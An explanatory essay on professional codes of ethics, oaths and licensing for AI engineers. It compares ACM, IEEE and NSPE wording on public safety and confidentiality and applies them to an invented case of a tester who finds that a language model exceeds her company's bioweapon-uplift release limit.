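# Professional codes of ethics and proposed oaths for AI engineers

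## What codes, oaths and licences are, and which of them bind AI engineers

A professional code of ethics is a written set of duties that a professional body asks or requires its members to follow. Doctors, lawyers and many engineers work under such codes and can lose their licence for a serious breach. Most people who build AI systems have no such licence. Several computing societies publish codes that cover AI work, and some researchers want AI scientists to take an oath modelled on the Hippocratic oath, but an engineer can spend a whole career at an AI company without accepting a code or an oath.

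For the purposes of a code, an AI engineer is anyone whose technical work shapes the training, testing or release of an AI system, whatever their job title. D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, points out that people come to AI research from medicine, agriculture, finance and the military as well as from computer science, while medical practitioners are much more alike. This variety makes it harder to say what every AI engineer ought to know.

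Three professional societies publish the codes closest to AI engineers' work. ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, was founded in 1947 and brings together people who research, teach and practise computing. Its current code, published in 2018, was the first update since 1992, according to ACM (2018).

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers electrical engineering, computing and neighbouring fields. Under its code, members agree, among other things, to improve public understanding of new technologies, including "intelligent systems".

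By its own account, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) began in 1934 as a society for engineers with a US state licence. It now also admits engineers working towards one. NSPE has little to do with computing, but its code contains a standard example of the paramountcy clause, which puts the safety, health and welfare of the public before all other duties, including those to the employer.

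### Code, oath and licence

A profession is an occupation whose members claim specialised knowledge, accept duties to the public in how they use it, and have some way of holding one another to those duties. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, writing about an earlier ACM code, explain that associations have used codes to establish their standing as professions and to persuade the public that they can regulate themselves. A code alone was not enough for the second purpose, so associations paired it with a board to review members' conduct.

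A professional society's code binds its members, and the heaviest penalty the society can impose is expulsion. Some codes are much more specific than others. NSPE's has six short canons followed by several pages of rules, nearly all saying what engineers "shall" or "shall not" do. Since 1954, a Board of Ethical Review has used hypothetical cases to show how they apply. ACM's code is meant to be less specific. Donald Gotterbarn, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2018 text, described it as a basis for ethical decisions and said the committee had not designed it as an algorithm for making them.

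Antitrust law also limits what a private society can put in its code. NSPE's code used to forbid competitive bidding, so members could not compete for a job on price. NSPE defended the ban as a safety measure, arguing that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that a professional association cannot restrict competition under antitrust law on the theory that competition itself harms the public. NSPE then deleted the ban, according to its history of the code (NSPE 2026). But in a statement that NSPE still prints under the code, its executive committee notes that the ruling left the rules of state licensing boards in force, including rules against competitive bidding. If the members of an AI society agreed not to race one another to release new models, they might face the same objection, however good their reasons,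 while a public board might have more room to make such a rule.

An oath is a personal promise about how one will behave at work, usually spoken or signed before witnesses. A society or school may supply the words, but the promise binds only the person who makes it. Someone who breaks it loses some self-respect and perhaps the witnesses' good opinion, but nobody can file a complaint unless the oath is tied to a code or a licence. In NSPE's *Engineers Creed* (2021), US engineers pledge to place "the public welfare above all other considerations". NSPE compares the creed to the Hippocratic oath and says it is widely used at engineering graduations and at ceremonies where new engineers receive their licence certificates. D'Agostino notes that even most medical schools do not require graduates to recite the Hippocratic oath.

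Licensure is a legal rule that only people approved by a public board may do certain work or use a certain title. A licensed engineer in the United States, called a professional engineer or PE, has normally finished a four-year degree, passed an exam on fundamentals, worked for four years under another PE and passed a second exam on practice. According to NSPE, only PEs have the authority to sign and seal engineering plans and to offer their services to the public. Wyoming passed the first such law in 1907, and Montana was the last state to follow, in 1947. NSPE describes the licence as "not mandatory for all career paths", and many states have an industrial exemption for engineers who work inside a company on its own products.

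The boards that grant these licences are public bodies, although members of the occupation hold most seats. *Squared* (2026), a statistical yearbook from the national council of engineering and surveying boards (NCEES), lists 69 boards with 623 seats. Licensed engineers and surveyors fill about two thirds of the seats, and members of the public fill 97. Governors appoint most board members.

Medicine has the same arrangement, with more elaborate penalties. According to *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, a state board can reprimand or fine a physician, order further training, restrict what the physician may do, or suspend or revoke the licence. One ground for discipline is failure to meet the accepted standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution expected of a competent physician. When one state disciplines a physician who also holds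 a licence in another, the federation alerts the other state's board within 24 hours, and that board can open its own case.

### Four occupations compared

The table sets out what each person answers to at work, leaving aside the criminal and civil law that applies to everybody.

| Person | What binds them | Who issues it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US physician | State licence and the state's Medical Practice Act | State legislature and medical board | Anything from a reprimand or fine to loss of the right to practise in that state |
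| Licensed civil engineer (PE) | State licence and the board's rules of conduct | State legislature and engineering board | Up to loss of the licence, and with it the power to sign and seal plans |
| ACM member | ACM's code | ACM | At most, expulsion from ACM |
| Machine learning engineer at an AI company, with no memberships | Employment contract and company policy | The employer | At most, the job |

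The machine learning engineer can join ACM, which expects every member to commit to its code and can expel those who break it. But an expelled member can still write software for a living, and would probably keep the same job. Gotterbarn told Xconomy for *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but that "it didn't happen a lot."

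AI engineers are also more distant than doctors from the people their work affects. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist and visiting researcher at Google, told D'Agostino that AI practitioners, unlike doctors, need no licence and "may never meet those most impacted by their work". Medical boards depend heavily on complaints from patients, who know which doctor treated them. People harmed by an AI system will seldom know the name of any engineer who worked on it, so if AI engineering copied medicine's complaints process, most complaints would probably come from colleagues.

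A civil engineer is subject to a state board's rules whether or not he or she joins NSPE. NSPE acknowledges that state boards adopt their own codes of conduct, which overlap with its own. This matters because few licensed engineers seem to be NSPE members. *Reach 26,000 Multidisciplinary Engineering Professionals with National Society of Professional Engineers*, by NSPE's advertising agent Multiview, offers companies an audience of 26,000, a sales figure that may well include students. *How Many Engineers are Licensed in the United States*, a page from the training company PDH-Pro, gives the national council's count of 494,542 licences that engineers held in their home state in 2022. On these rough numbers, NSPE reaches about one licensed engineer in twenty.

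### How many people the computing codes reach

Computing has no such backstop, so the reach of its codes depends on how many people choose to join its professional societies. ACM had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year (Crick, 2026, *New role*). More than half live outside the United States. IEEE is about five times as large. IEEE (2025) announced that its membership had passed 500,000 for the first time, and it now reports more than 533,000 members in over 190 countries.

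People who write software are not licensed, so nobody keeps a register of them and any total is an estimate. If there were only ten million worldwide, well below the usual industry estimates, ACM's entire membership would equal about 1 percent of them, and ACM and IEEE together about 6 percent. The 6 percent figure is generous because it assumes that every member writes software and that nobody belongs to both societies. Many IEEE members work on power grids, radio or electronics, and both societies include academics and students.

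The share among AI engineers could be higher, because many come from research, where ACM and IEEE run conferences and publish journals, but it could also be lower. Neither membership total shows how many members work at AI companies, and a society that wanted its code to matter there would benefit from finding out.

The PE licence isn't filling the gap either. NCEES records 29,838 PE exams in the year to September 2025, of which 26 were in computer engineering, including five taken by repeat candidates.

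### Codes for people, companies and models

Some documents called codes place no duty on any individual engineer, but are easily mistaken for codes of professional ethics. NSPE's code clearly applies to individuals. In a note at the end, NSPE reasons that only real persons can perform professional services and that real persons also set the policies of businesses, so an engineer's duties are the same whatever the legal form of the business. A separate rule forbids engineers to use a company as a "cloak" for unethical acts.

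ACM also hopes to influence companies. According to Xconomy, its 2018 code urges companies and their staff to reduce the harmful effects of their products and, where they cannot, to keep some products off the market. But companies are not members, and ACM has few ways to penalise them. Gotterbarn's example was that an organisation might not be invited back if it let an employee keep bullying people at a conference.

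Some writers think ethical standards should apply to the company rather than the individual engineer. Berengueres and Sandell (2023), in *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models*, argue that existing codes for information technology suit traditional engineering but fail for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a company that sells a chatbot is in effect selling content. They would borrow from journalism, where publishers employ fact-checkers, set rules on naming sources, appoint an ombudsman to hear readers' complaints and dismiss reporters who invent things. The paper argues by analogy and does not test whether these practices would work in an AI company. It does identify a weakness in codes for individuals. One of its main concerns is what goes into a model's training data and whether the company discloses it, and an engineer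 who published that information acting alone would very likely be breaking a duty of confidence to the employer.

Leaving ethics to companies is a problem because a company can usually undo whatever it has set up. In 2019, D'Agostino recalls, Google cancelled an AI ethics board less than two weeks after forming it, when employees objected to one of its members. Public pledges by companies are not much more binding. By June 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, had collected voluntary signatures from 274 companies and organisations and 3,806 individuals for a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

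A code for AI models describes how a system, rather than a person, should behave. Microsoft published a draft of one in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document concentrates on keeping humans in control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and will guide the company's model development in 2027 and beyond. A model cannot hold a licence or answer to a disciplinary body, which hears complaints against members of a profession and can punish them. If a model departs from its code, the fault lies with the people who trained it, tested it and decided to release it. A code that binds people is the place to set out whether any of them had a duty to speak up and what protection they would have had.

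### The steps in drafting a code

Anyone writing a code for AI engineers has several decisions to make, and it helps to take them in order. There is little point in designing penalties before settling the duties, or in building a licensing system around a code without asking whether codes affect conduct.

1. Choose the duty that comes first when duties conflict, above all when the public's safety and the employer's wishes pull apart.
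2. Apply the existing ACM and IEEE codes to a concrete case, such as a decision to release a model, and see what they already settle.
3. Word the oath, if there is to be one, so that the person taking it can tell what would count as breaking it.
4. Look at the evidence on whether codes and oaths change what people do.
5. Decide whom to bind. If one engineer refuses a task and an unbound colleague does it the next morning, the refusal has achieved very little.
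6. Decide whether to back the code with a licence. This means understanding why software engineers have none, and then working out which tasks an AI licence would cover and who would grant it.
7. Set up a disciplinary body, and protect the engineers who follow the code from employers who would rather they had not.
8. Write separate duties for catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, up to human extinction. Discipline after the event is of little use there, so these duties have to take effect before the harm occurs.

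## Putting public safety above the employer

Most engineering codes now begin with a paramountcy clause, which usually requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The first American codes put clients and employers first, and the engineering societies took about sixty years to reverse the order.

### How the public came first

In 1906 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), which later became part of IEEE, voted to turn a speech by its president into a code. Its board adopted the code in March 1912, and *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) reprints the text. The code required an engineer to consider the protection of a client's or employer's interests "his first professional obligation". His duties to the public were mostly about information: he should help people understand engineering and keep technical arguments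 out of the newspapers. He also had to make every effort to remedy dangerous defects and bring them to the attention of his client or employer. If they ignored him, he could leave, but the code did not provide for reporting the defects to anyone else.

The six rules in the 1914 code of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) cover only clients and other engineers, not the public. According to ASCE (2007), the thinking at the time was that personal honour would protect the public better than regulation.

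In 1924 the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to unite engineers of every kind, adopted the first of these codes to use the word "paramount". It made the duty to the public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that neither this code nor the other early attempts at reform achieved much.

In the 1940s, the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD), a coordinating body for the technical societies, produced a common code. NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* records that NSPE's board approved the ECPD canons in 1946, and Luegenbiehl and Davis report that all eight major engineering societies had adopted or assented to them by the end of 1947. AIEE incorporated them into its own code in 1950, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*. Canon 4 required engineers to have "due regard" for the life and health of the public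 and of employees. The phrase is weak, because an engineer who thinks hard about a danger and then goes along with it can claim to have given it due regard. NSPE set a stronger requirement in its own Rules of Professional Conduct, which it adopted in 1957 and replaced in 1964. Rule 9 required engineers to regard their duty to the public welfare as paramount.

Histories of the clause usually start later. The encyclopedia overview *Engineering Ethics* dates the change to 1974, when ECPD adopted a new code that included the paramount duty. Vivian Weil (2005), in a separate entry also called *Engineering Ethics*, describes societies in the mid-1970s that were no longer satisfied with "due regard". ASCE followed in 1976, after two of its committees had complained that its code did not mention the public welfare, which they considered the engineer's primary concern (ASCE 2011). The clause became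 common in the 1970s, but its wording was already fifty years old. It still isn't universal. NCEES's comparison of American codes, *U.S. Codes of Ethics handout 2019* (2019), includes one from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, last updated in 2017, that requires members to give "due regard" to public safety.

IEEE's 1979 code did not use the word "paramount", but it required members to protect the public's safety unconditionally and to be faithful agents of their employers only where this was consistent with the rest of the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that this puts the public first just as effectively. In 1990 IEEE replaced that code with ten short principles, which dropped the duty to employers. Members now agreed "to accept responsibility in making engineering decisions consistent with" the public's safety, health and welfare, but nothing in the new text ranked safety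 above anything else. IEEE's board did not add "hold paramount" until November 2017.

### One engineer under seven wordings

An early NSPE ethics opinion is a good case for comparing these texts. A manufacturer has a contract to build a fully automated mass transportation system, and the assembly fails its final tests. The engineer who manages the responsible department reports the failure to his superiors. They tell him that the company will ship the equipment anyway to meet the contract and will not tell the client about the tests, and they ship it despite his objection.

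Two of the codes in the comparison come from computing. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly approved the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* in 1999. A task force led by Donald Gotterbarn, which included Michael Davis, drafted it. ACM's 2018 code puts the relevant phrase in its preamble, as advice on how to think when several principles apply at once.

| Code | Main wording | What the transit engineer must do |
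|---|---|---|
| AIEE, 1912 | Employer's interests are the "first professional obligation" | Press the employer to fix the defects |
| ECPD canons, 1940s | "Due regard" for life and health | Warn those responsible and explain the likely consequences |
| NSPE, current | "Hold paramount" the public's safety, health and welfare | Notify the employer and also an outside authority |
| IEEE, 1990 | Make decisions "consistent with" public safety | Keep his own decisions safe and disclose the danger promptly, to a recipient the code leaves open |
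| IEEE, current | "Hold paramount" the public's safety, health and welfare | Disclose the danger promptly, putting safety first, though the recipient is still open |
| ACM/IEEE-CS, 1999 | Act "consistently with the public interest" | Refuse approval and disclose the danger to "appropriate persons or authorities" |
| ACM, 2018 | "The public good is the paramount consideration" | Put the public good first in working out what to do; the phrase itself names no step |

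The 1999 code doesn't use the word "paramount" in its principles, though its preamble makes concern for the public's health, safety and welfare "primary". It still gives this engineer clearer instructions than IEEE's current code does. Under IEEE's 1990 wording, he could argue that shipping was his superiors' decision, that his own decisions had all been safe, and that he had disclosed the danger by telling them. The 2017 change makes that argument harder, but he still has to work out for himself whom else to tell.

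Canon 1 of the NSPE code makes public safety "paramount", so it takes priority over canon 4, which makes engineers the "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers. IEEE's current code contains no duty of loyalty to the employer. The competing duty is in the engineer's employment contract, which IEEE cannot change.

The 1999 code also differs from NSPE's when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Under clause 1.03, software engineers approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and it passes appropriate tests, while NSPE's reporting rule applies when there is a danger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, unanimously recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the O-rings, the seals between booster segments, from working, but they had almost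 no test results below 40°F and had to extrapolate. The Space Center wanted to launch, and Thiokol's management asked the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to think like a manager rather than an engineer. He changed his mind, the launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died. Under a rule like clause 1.03, Lund could have refused without proving that the seals would fail, because he had no good grounds for believing they would hold.

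That clause would suit AI engineers, who often have to judge a system on little evidence. But the 1999 code weakens it by putting "as appropriate" before the list of clauses it belongs to.

### Rule II.1.a, step by step

Rule II.1.a of the NSPE code turns the first canon into an instruction. Engineers whose judgement is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Each part of the rule has caused some difficulty.

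An engineer's judgement can be overruled only if the engineer has formed one and told somebody with the power to reject it. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review interprets this condition broadly. In its *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (Case 89-7), a client hired an engineer to check the structure of an occupied 60-year-old apartment building that the client wanted to sell. The structure was sound, but the client confided that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable codes and that he did not intend to repair anything. The engineer, whose expertise was in neither field, warned him that the occupants could get hurt, mentioned the conversation briefly in a confidential report and did nothing more. The board held that the engineer should have reported the violations to the public authorities, even though it is a stretch to say that the client overruled a professional judgement.

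A company could try to avoid the rule by never asking for the engineer's judgement. The guidelines that ECPD published with its 1977 canons handle this better. They require engineers who observe dangerous conditions to inform the proper authority, whether or not anyone has overruled them, and to report when nobody has made an adequate safety review. An AI engineer will often know that a company has skipped a test long before anyone knows what the test would have shown, so a duty to report the missing test applies much earlier than a duty to report dangerous conditions.

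The reporting rule applies only to dangers to life or property. In NSPE's 1987 code, which Luegenbiehl and Davis reprint, it covered dangers to the public's "safety, health, property or welfare". A hiring model that unfairly rejects older applicants harms their welfare, which canon 1 protects, but it does not endanger their lives or property, so the narrower rule does not apply. Where there is no danger to safety, NSPE's board has left reporting to the engineer's conscience. EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, a training course, reprints the board's account of Case 82-5, in which an engineer at a defence company reported excessive costs and delays by subcontractors and his employer rejected the reports. The board concluded that he had a right, but no duty, to take the matter further.

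The engineer must then notify two recipients, joined in the code by "and", so telling only the employer is not enough. In the transit case, NSPE said the engineer should first exhaust every avenue of appeal inside the company, then tell the company that he intends to go outside it, and then give the facts to the client and the responsible authorities. This order gives the employer a last chance to put things right and protects the engineer from the charge of going behind the company's back.

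In an emergency there may be no time for this. In Case 90-5, tenants were suing their landlord over defects in their building. The landlord's lawyer hired an engineer as an expert witness. The engineer found structural faults that the tenants had not noticed, and he believed the faults put their lives in immediate danger. The lawyer told him to keep quiet because of the lawsuit. NSPE held that he had to make "absolutely certain" that the tenants and the authorities knew at once.

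The rule leaves the engineer to decide which authority is "appropriate". This is easy for an apartment building, because a local official enforces the building code. An engineer worried about an AI model may have no such official to notify, or may find several agencies that each think another is responsible. A code for AI engineers should therefore name the authority, or at least specify the powers it needs, because an engineer could comply with the rule by notifying an office that has no power to protect anyone.

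An engineer's duty can also go beyond notification. In Case 84-5, an engineer advised a client to pay for a full-time representative on a potentially dangerous construction site. The client thought this too expensive, and the engineer continued with the project. The board found that he had put the client's costs before public safety and should have insisted or refused to continue. Sometimes even leaving the project is wrong. An opinion on the Online Ethics Center's website recalls a case in which an engineer had the power to issue a permit. The board decided that withdrawing would have been unethical because his duty was to stay and refuse the permit. The same reasoning would apply to an AI engineer whose signature the company needs before it can release a model, but it would hardly apply to one of fifty people who worked on the training data.

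### How much weight "paramount" carries

Taken literally, "paramount" means that any gain in safety, however small, outweighs every other consideration. Luegenbiehl and Davis come close to this reading in another example, about an engineer who learns that the president of her society has been bribing officials. They say she may consider the effects on herself, the president or the profession only when choosing between actions that protect the public equally well. But they reject any reading that forbids engineers from ever putting anyone at risk, because it would rule out aircraft, mountain tunnels and chemical plants.

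Holding both positions is hard when risk comes in degrees. Another month of testing nearly always removes a little more danger, so a company that gave safety strict priority would never finish testing. Giving safety a very heavy weight instead, say a hundred times that of the employer's interests, would let the company finish products, but a large enough profit could then outweigh any danger, which the clause exists to prevent.

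Weil reports an alternative to strict priority from the textbook writers Harris, Pritchard and Rabins, who suggest that engineers must first meet a threshold of safety and may only then balance other factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in a year. A company can ship now with a chance of one in two million, or wait six months and reduce it to one in three million. Strict priority would require the company to wait, but the threshold reading lets it choose. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the engineer must object however much the product would earn. Weil adds that this reading can help engineers insist on safety with managers, who tend to treat it as one factor among several to trade off.

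This seems the most workable of the readings, but somebody has to set the threshold. NSPE's rule II.1.b requires engineers to approve only documents that conform to "applicable standards", which works well for a type of bridge that engineers have built for a century. Lund had no such standard for O-rings in freezing weather. AI engineers also lack standards for many of the dangers their systems might pose, so a code that only requires them to meet accepted standards gives them very little guidance.

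Where there is no number, a principle from the philosopher Kenneth Alpern, which Weil also describes, offers some help. Engineers owe more care when the possible harm is greater and when their own part in producing it would be more central. On this principle, the person who runs the last safety test before release owes much more care than the person who wrote the billing page.

### Who counts as the public

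If Lund had read a code of ethics that night, he would have found a duty to the public, but he might have wondered whether "the public" included the seven astronauts, who worked for his company's client. The ECPD canons of the 1940s mentioned employees as well as the public, while the later codes mention only the public.

Luegenbiehl and Davis try several meanings of "the public". If it means everybody together, then a danger that threatens only children, or only people with bad lungs, isn't a danger to the public, and the clause protects too few people. If it means anybody at all, engineers can hardly build anything. They settle on defining the public as people who cannot protect themselves from an engineer's work because they lack the information, the technical knowledge or the time to think. The same person can therefore belong to the public for one danger and not for another. The astronauts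 knew about the ice forming on the boosters and could have called off the launch because of it, but they did not know about the O-rings. Lund could have met his duty either by refusing to approve the launch or by insisting that someone brief the astronauts and let them decide.

Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that an employee who doesn't know about a risk cannot have asked for extra pay to take it. This is their reply to the possible objection that employees accept the risks of their job in return for their wage.

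Their definition also works well for AI. A tester whom the company has fully briefed on a model's faults has accepted the risk to himself, while a colleague who uses the same model without the briefing is still a member of the public. An on-screen warning does not necessarily change that, because the test is whether people understand the danger and can avoid it. Users also cannot consent for others. If someone uses a model to defraud another person, the victim will not have seen the warning. For such dangers, the engineer cannot take Lund's second option of briefing the people at risk, and can only make the system safer or refuse to approve it.

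### When safety conflicts with confidentiality

Engineers usually learn about a danger through their work, so reporting it often means disclosing information they have promised to keep secret. NSPE's code has two inconsistent rules on such disclosures. Rule III.4 forbids engineers from disclosing an employer's confidential information without consent, with no exceptions. Rule II.1.c also requires consent, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code".

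In Case 89-7, about the apartment building, the board had to reconcile the duty of secrecy with the duty to report dangers. It argued that nobody should read one section of the code in isolation. Section II.1.a requires engineers to report dangers, so the code required this disclosure and the exception in II.1.c applied. Safety also had to prevail because canon 1 uses the word "paramount". The argument is sound, but an engineer would have struggled to work it out in advance. The board admitted that its three earlier opinions on II.1.c had left it unclear which parts of the code released an engineer from secrecy.

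Clause 2.05 of the 1999 software engineering code includes the exception in the duty of confidentiality itself, requiring engineers to keep information private where doing so is "consistent with the public interest and consistent with the law". This is simpler than NSPE's approach, but the exception is much wider. An engineer who published the contents of a model's training data could argue under clause 2.05 that the public had an interest in knowing. Under NSPE's rules the same engineer would have little defence, since no life or property was in danger. A company would probably accept NSPE's narrower exception more readily, and an engineer would find it easier to tell whether it applied.

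When no one is in danger, an engineer's duty of confidentiality takes priority. In Case 82-2, an engineer inspected a house for a prospective buyer, found it in generally good condition, and sent a copy of his report to the estate agents handling the sale. The buyer complained that this weakened his bargaining position, and the board agreed that the engineer had acted unethically.

An employer may sue or dismiss an engineer for a disclosure that the code permits, because a professional society cannot cancel a contract. The engineer should also disclose no more than the danger requires. If an AI engineer finds a way to make a model give instructions for a poison, the people who can fix the problem need the details. Publishing the method would put the public at greater risk, so the paramount duty to public safety is a reason to keep it from the public.

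### Whether engineers should set policy

Samuel Florman, an engineer who wrote sceptically about engineering ethics, thought that engineers owed the public careful and reliable work. Anything more, he thought, gave them too much power, since people who never voted for them would have to live with the results. The encyclopedia overview quotes his argument that soldiers do not decide when to go to war and judges do not write the laws, so engineers should not "decide the uses to which we put our technology".

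The usual reply, which the overview also gives, is that engineers are best placed to know what a technology may do and what is wrong with it. They can warn employers and the public, help write technical standards and investigate failures, and still leave the decision to others.

That reply works well for rule II.1.a. The engineer in the transit case tells the client and the authorities that the trains failed their tests, and leaves them to decide what to do. Their decision would be no more democratic if they didn't know about the failures. The reply is weaker where an engineer has to refuse approval, since a refusal can stop a project that elected officials want. Even then, the officials can overrule the engineer openly and take responsibility for it.

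Florman has a stronger case against "welfare" and "the public good", because people disagree about what these terms include and engineers have no special training to settle it. Engineers may also confuse the public's welfare with their own. NSPE defended its old ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure, but the ban also protected engineers' fees. A professional society for AI engineers that claimed to speak for the public good could make the same mistake when deciding who may build models or how fast.

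People who draft a code for AI engineers can meet much of this objection by separating the two kinds of duty. When a system endangers life or health, engineers know things that others need to know, so the code can reasonably require them to report the danger and withhold approval. On questions such as whether a model should replace call-centre workers, the drafters can ask engineers to be honest about what the model does and leave the choice to employers, voters and legislators.

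## Applying the ACM and IEEE codes to a release decision

In an invented case, Ruth tests language models at an AI company whose safety policy limits how much a model may help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. To measure that help, she gives people with no training in biology a harmless planning exercise that needs similar skills. Of 40 volunteers who use only a search engine, 8 complete it, compared with 15 of another 40 who also use the new model. The model raises the success rate by 17.5 percentage points, and the policy forbids releasing any model that raises it by more than 10.

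The release is a week away, and Ruth's manager wants to keep the date and fix the problem in an update six weeks later. He also points out, fairly, that the groups are small. If Ruth began with no expectation either way, the chance that the model's true effect is under the limit is a little over one in five.

Assume that Ruth belongs to both ACM and IEEE and that her manager belongs to ACM.

### How machine learning got into the ACM code

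ACM's previous code dated from 1992. *Making a Positive Impact*, the Communications of the ACM article that presented the first draft of a new code, reported that by 2016 many of the questions reaching ACM's ethics committee were about AI, machine learning and robotics. A task force under Donald Gotterbarn published three drafts for comment and rewrote the text after each round. ACM's council adopted the result on 22 June 2018. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that ACM had started the revision to keep up with technical change in areas including AI and cybersecurity, though the work coincided with the scandals at Uber and Facebook.

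Some members wanted principles written specifically for AI. Communications of the ACM reported in 2017 that the task force refused because the code had to serve everyone in computing and the duties for any one technology followed from the general principles. For example, the task force said that principle 2.5, on evaluating systems, requires people in AI to analyse the future impacts of "self-mutating code". It planned to cover particular technologies in supporting materials, which are easier to change than a code.

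ACM's second and third drafts called for extraordinary care with "self-changing systems", which became "machine learning systems" in the final text. The magazine's articles on the drafts came out before that change, so they don't explain it. Ruth's model will stay the same after release until the company updates it, so under the draft wording her manager could have argued that it was not self-changing, but he can hardly deny that it uses machine learning.

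The task force also had to choose between "must" and "should". The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics* explains that principles sometimes conflict, and a person who "must" follow two conflicting principles will break the code whatever they do. With "should", one principle can give way to another, and the person can explain why. The final code uses "must" only five times in its principles, including once in the duty to report major risks, where the third draft had "should".

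### Principle 1.2: reporting signs of risk

The guidance for Principle 1.2 of the ACM code (2018), "Avoid harm", includes an obligation to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". Ruth's result is such a sign, and she does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The code's second draft limited this obligation to serious harm, but the final text does not.

Before reporting, she has to assess the situation carefully, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". She could check the scoring, ask a colleague to repeat the analysis, and test another 80 volunteers. If the second test gave the same success rates, the chance that the true effect was under the limit would fall to about one in seven. But she should report the first result while the second test is running, because a better measurement would be of little use if it arrived on the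 morning of the release.

Under the guidance, if leaders "do not act to curtail or mitigate such risks", it "may be necessary ...". The text does not specify whom to tell, how serious the risk has to be or how long to wait.

Ruth's manager will reply that he is acting, because he has promised an update. Readers could disagree about whether that is enough. The promise does not prevent misuse during the first six weeks, when anyone can already use the model. His reply would be more convincing if he also reduced the risk in the meantime, for example by blocking questions about dangerous biology or giving access only to customers the company has vetted.

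Principle 1.2 also treats intended and unintended harm differently. People who cause intended harm have to make sure that it is ethically justified, a rule the task force added to make clear that members may work in the defence industry. People who cause unintended harm have to undo or mitigate it. Nobody at Ruth's company wants a customer to make a weapon, so any harm would count as unintended, but the company couldn't undo an epidemic by updating the model. Its staff would also have known about the risk when they released the model. The code has no separate rule for harm that people foresee without wanting it, but it requires them to minimise both kinds of harm, which is hard to reconcile with releasing the model unchanged.

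### Principle 1.7: what Ruth may disclose

Ruth's test results are confidential. Principle 1.7 says professionals should protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has violated the law, "organizational regulations" or the code. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities".

The company's limit is an organisational regulation, so the exception seems to fit. But the policy forbids releasing a model that is over the limit, not building one, so a week before release the result alone doesn't show a violation. On a strict reading, Ruth has no evidence of a violation until release day, when it is too late to prevent harm. It seems better to read the policy as violated when the manager orders the release, because the exception would then cover cases where disclosure could still prevent harm. This reading also gives Ruth a practical reason to ask for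 his decision in writing.

The company could get around this by raising its limit to 20 points before the release. The release would then comply with company policy, and Ruth would have to argue that it violated the ACM code. The third draft would have made her position easier because it let professionals break confidentiality whenever another principle of the code required it. Under that draft, the duty to report risks might have been enough to justify disclosure.

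ACM does not define "appropriate authorities". A government office responsible for biological security would surely qualify, and a newspaper probably would not. Whoever Ruth tells, she should share the model's actual answers about weapons only with the few people who need them.

### Principle 2.3: when to break a rule

Under principle 2.3, professionals must follow existing rules unless they have "a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". These rules include laws and the policies of any organisations the professionals belong to.

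This principle is more awkward for the manager than for Ruth, because he wants to depart from company policy. Losing sales to a competitor is not an ethical justification. He might say that doctors would have a better model six weeks sooner, which is at least an ethical reason, but he would have to show that it outweighs the risk. If he thinks the limit is too strict, he should first consider challenging it through the company's channels.

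Ruth faces the same test if she wants to break her confidentiality agreement. She should consider using internal channels first, but the word "consider" means she can skip them when there is no time. If she breaks the agreement, she "must consider potential consequences and accept responsibility for that action". Those consequences could include dismissal or a lawsuit.

### Principle 2.5: evaluating a machine learning system

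The manager can find his best argument in principle 2.5. Under its guidance, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should either keep reassessing its risk while people use it or not deploy it. The manager can say that he plans to reassess the risk by releasing the model, watching how people use it and updating it.

The guidance allows a company to release a system without knowing all its risks, and it would otherwise be hard to release any language model. But this allowance covers risks that the company cannot predict, and Ruth has already measured this one. Principle 2.9, on security, fits her case better. It says that where misuse is predictable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". The words "may be" mean that this is not a ban.

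The reporting duty is stricter. Any issue that might result in major risk "must be reported to appropriate parties". The wording doesn't specify who must report it, but since Ruth found the problem, she can't safely assume that someone else will. The second draft was clearer about the recipients, directing reports to people with the "opportunity and/or responsibility to resolve them". If ACM meant the same by "appropriate parties", telling the manager is not enough once he has decided to leave the problem until after the release, and Ruth has to reach a person or committee that can stop the release.

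She also has to describe the result honestly. Principle 1.3 classes deliberately false or misleading claims as violations of the code, without using the word "should". If the manager asks her to write that the model met the limit, she has to refuse. She can't exaggerate the result either, so her report should give the 17.5 points, the size of the groups and the chance that the true effect is lower.

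One of the fictional cases ACM printed with its code involves a similar decision. Quinn, a medical researcher, has built a tool that links three sets of anonymous records and wants to publish its source code so that others can check it. In its analysis, ACM warns that people could use the code to identify patients, so Quinn's team should first consult its ethics review board, though the board might not have the expertise to see that releasing the code amounts to releasing the merged data. ACM suggests sharing the code only on request and under restricted terms.

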